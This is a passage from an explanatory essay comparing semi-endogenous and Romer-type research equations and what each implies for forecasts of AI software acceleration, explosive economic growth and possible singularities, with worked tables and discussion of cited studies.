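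Trammell's best guess is still that ideas getting harder to find explains most, but not all, of the long decline in technological progress per researcher. He finds it hard to believe the implication that an economy could grow enormously faster just by making fewer products.

The two thought experiments show how much could depend on this choice. Growth starts at 2% a year in every row of the table, and λ is 1 in the first four.

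| Model | After a tenfold jump in researchers | When research input rises with technology |
|---|---|---|
| Romer-type, β = 0 | 20% a year permanently | singularity in year 50 |
| Semi-endogenous, β = 0.5 | 20%, back to 2% after 90 years | singularity in year 100 |
| Semi-endogenous, β = 1 | 20%, back to 2% after 45 years | 2% permanently |
| Semi-endogenous, β = 3 | 20%, back to 2% after 15 years | fades to 0.4% by year 100 |
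| Growth ceiling of 3% | 2.9% permanently | rises towards 3% |
| Product proliferation, ν = 0.25 | returns to 2%, with technology 1.8 times as high | settles at 2.7% |

Model family alone does not determine the outcome in the last column. Only the models in the first two rows lead to a singularity, and they belong to different families. The outcomes of the three fully endogenous models, in the first row and the last two, differ more from one another than those of the first two rows do.

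### A different equation for software

The forecast by Chan and colleagues is easy to recalculate with other equations. In their model, the pace of progress depends on λ − β, which is 0.39. A Romer-type equation with λ = 0.39 and β = 0 has the same difference, so it predicts the same path.

| Equation | Software quality after 6 months | Software quality after 12 months | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
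|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues (λ = 1.40, β = 1.01) | 2.7 times | 13 times | 17 months |
| Romer-type (λ = 0.39, β = 0) | 2.7 times | 13 times | 17 months |
| Romer-type (λ = 1, β = 0) | 3 times | infinite after 9 months | 8 months |
| Ceiling at 1.5 times the initial pace | 2.6 times | 8 times | never |

If software kept doubling every 4.5 months, it would be 2.5 times as good after six months. All four equations give results close to that, so an observer could learn very little from half a year of progress about which was right. After a year, the equation with a ceiling gives a clearly lower result than the others.

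Progress can still speed up dramatically if the ceiling on its pace is high. Suppose the ceiling is 20 times the initial pace, and that without it λ would be 1 and β zero. Progress is then ten times as fast after about nine months, one month later than it would be with no ceiling. The pace eventually levels off, with software quality doubling about every nine days. Anyone who objects to a forecast because research cannot speed up for ever therefore has to estimate the limit.

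A cap on the number of AI researchers would also make the first two rows of the table differ. After a year, progress in both is 2.7 times as fast as at the start. Suppose a government then required the company to keep its AI research workforce at that size, which would mean moving chips to other uses as the software became more efficient. Progress would slow to its original pace within about five months if β were 1.01, but would stay 2.7 times as fast indefinitely if β were zero.

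Chan and colleagues want governments to consider limiting how much AI capabilities can increase in a given period, and to develop ways of pausing particular research workloads. A fixed limit on research labour would slow progress fairly strongly if ideas get harder to find at the rate they assume. If ideas do not get harder to find, the limit would only prevent further acceleration, and slowing progress would require cutting research labour.

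Bottlenecks further widen the gap between the two equations' forecasts, which were originally identical. According to Ho and Whitfill, a shortage of computing power for experiments might cut λ to about a third of its value. The semi-endogenous equation would then have a λ of 0.47 and a β of 1.01, and progress would slow down, with each doubling of software quality taking about 46% longer than the one before. The Romer-type equation would have a λ of 0.13, and progress would still speed up, reaching ten times its initial pace after about four years.

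The Romer-type equation is harder to reconcile with the past, though. If λ were 0.39 and research staff were growing 2.3-fold a year, as they recently were at OpenAI, software progress should have become nearly 40% faster each year. Over several years, that would have been hard to miss, even with imprecise data. A forecaster can avoid the problem by choosing a much lower λ, but then AI researchers would also speed up progress much less.

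### A different equation for the economy

The results for the economy depend on how much of production machines can do. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, b is 1 when machines and AI workers can do everything. Suppose that, in this case, the stock of machines initially grows by 10% a year and technology by 2%, so output grows by 12%, and that people spend a constant share of output on research.

| Ideas equation | Output growth reaches 30% a year | Singularity |
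|---|---|---|
| Semi-endogenous (λ = 1, β = 3) | year 21 | year 34 |
| Romer-type (λ = 1, β = 0) | year 11 | year 15 |
| Growth ceiling of 3% | year 36 | never |

In all three cases, growth exceeds 30% and the economy is transformed within a lifetime. The choice of equation shifts the date when growth passes 30% by up to 25 years and determines whether growth ever becomes infinite.

Erdil and Besiroglu make the same point with a calculation that assumes no technological progress. They estimate that, at 2023 prices, the hardware for an AI worker as productive as the average American would have cost about $15,000 if its software were as efficient as a human brain. Investing about a fifth of output, a normal share for a Western country, would then be enough for the economy to grow by more than 30% a year, because new AI workers would very quickly earn enough to pay for more of them. This result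 doesn't depend on a theory of research, but it does require an AI that can do an average person's whole job.

The choice of research theory matters much more if people remain essential. Suppose b is 0.6, the number of people stays constant, and output initially grows by 5% a year. In the semi-endogenous model, growth falls to about 4.2% after 50 years and 3.7% after a century, because r + b is only 0.93. In the Romer-type model, output becomes infinite after about 28 years. With the 3% ceiling on technology growth, output growth rises and levels off at 7.5%.

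A b of 0.6 could mean that machines can do only 60% of jobs. Scarce land or energy could also lower b that far, even with full automation, but only if resources were far more important than they are today.

### How much depends on the family

Short-run forecasts often don't need a theory that holds indefinitely. They depend on how much faster progress would be with more research today, and how quickly the next few improvements would make further ones harder to find. A semi-endogenous model with r well above 1 can give nearly the same estimates of both as a Romer-type model. In that case, it makes little practical difference that growth in the semi-endogenous model would eventually fade if research input stopped growing.

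Under Epoch AI's default numbers, the difference grows with time. If spending on software research stayed constant, software in *GATE* would be 3 times as efficient after two years with the default β of 0.32, and 3.7 times as efficient with β set to zero. After ten years, the figures would be 24 times and 135 times, so a given chip could run nearly six times as many AI workers with β at zero. The gap would be larger if *GATE* did not also slow software progress as efficiency approaches a maximum, which by default is 10,000 times today's level.

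The choice of model family therefore matters most for forecasts that run for decades or in which the feedback is barely strong enough to cause explosive growth. The American economy's r of about one third is well below the threshold at which automating research alone would cause explosive growth, so any prediction of it relies on machines also doing most of the production. A Romer-type model can predict explosive growth without that assumption. For AI software, current estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, and a modest change in a bottleneck could reverse the prediction.

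Product proliferation would matter on a different timescale. An AI company already concentrates its researchers on a few models and could continue to after automation, so there is little reason to expect it to spread its software research across many more products within two years. An economy with millions of firms is much more likely to respond to automation by launching more products. A forecaster could therefore reasonably use a semi-endogenous equation for software while doubting that it fits the whole economy.

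Forecasters can also account for the uncertainty by weighting each theory. Suppose someone thinks explosive growth is 50% likely if the semi-endogenous theory is right and impossible if it is wrong. If they give the theory Davidson's 75% probability, their forecast falls to about 38%. That reduction matters, but it is smaller than many disagreements about when AI will automate most work. It should be smaller still if some of the alternatives allow explosive growth, as Romer's does.

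Comparing the two families also leaves out some possibilities. Ord points out that most models make progress depend on technology raised to a fixed power, and in such models growth that stays faster than exponential always ends in a singularity. This equation therefore rules out double-exponential growth for any value of β.

### Economists who expect slower growth

Many economists expect AI to have a much smaller effect, for reasons that have little to do with β. Potlogea and Ho contrast their results with those of Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add less than 2% to American output over ten years. Changing the ideas equation would not eliminate that difference, because *GATE* already holds all technology outside computing constant and still predicts very fast growth, since AI automates so many tasks.

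The growth model an economist favours is a poor guide to how much growth they expect from AI. Charles Jones developed the semi-endogenous equation behind most of these forecasts, yet he expects weak links to delay large gains until machines do the vast majority of essential tasks. Philippe Aghion, who helped found the fully endogenous family of models, co-wrote one of the best-known papers on how AI could cause a singularity.

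Potlogea and Ho tested whether frictions would bring *GATE*'s forecasts closer to those of the sceptics. They made investors uncertain whether AI could ever do more than 30% of tasks, assumed that developers capture only part of the value of their research, and prevented workers who lost their jobs to AI from moving to other tasks. Growth was still 12% a year once AI could do 40% of tasks, and explosive around full automation. These results made them doubt confident scepticism about explosive growth, but they also think it is overconfident to treat such growth as nearly certain.

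The simulation's result for 2025 is a good reason to doubt the simulation itself. It implies that the world should have invested about $25 trillion in AI that year, roughly a quarter of world output, but actual investment was a tiny fraction of that. Potlogea and Ho take this partly as a sign that the world is investing too little. They also accept that investors may see obstacles the model leaves out, such as future regulation, taxes on unusually high profits, or the cost of automating physical work with robots.

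The simulation also leaves out the time businesses need to adopt new technology, and it assumes that AI can replace people in every task without needing a robot body. Both simplifications make the simulated growth too fast, regardless of which equation is used for research.

Erdil and Besiroglu consider regulation one of the more serious obstacles to explosive growth. Governments could keep growth ordinary by restricting the training of AI systems or forbidding their use in some occupations, even if the technology could make growth much faster. But Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that such limits would last, because the rewards for deploying advanced AI would be so large. Countries would generally have to cooperate for a long time to prevent explosive growth this way, while better algorithms and cheaper hardware made the systems easier for others to build.
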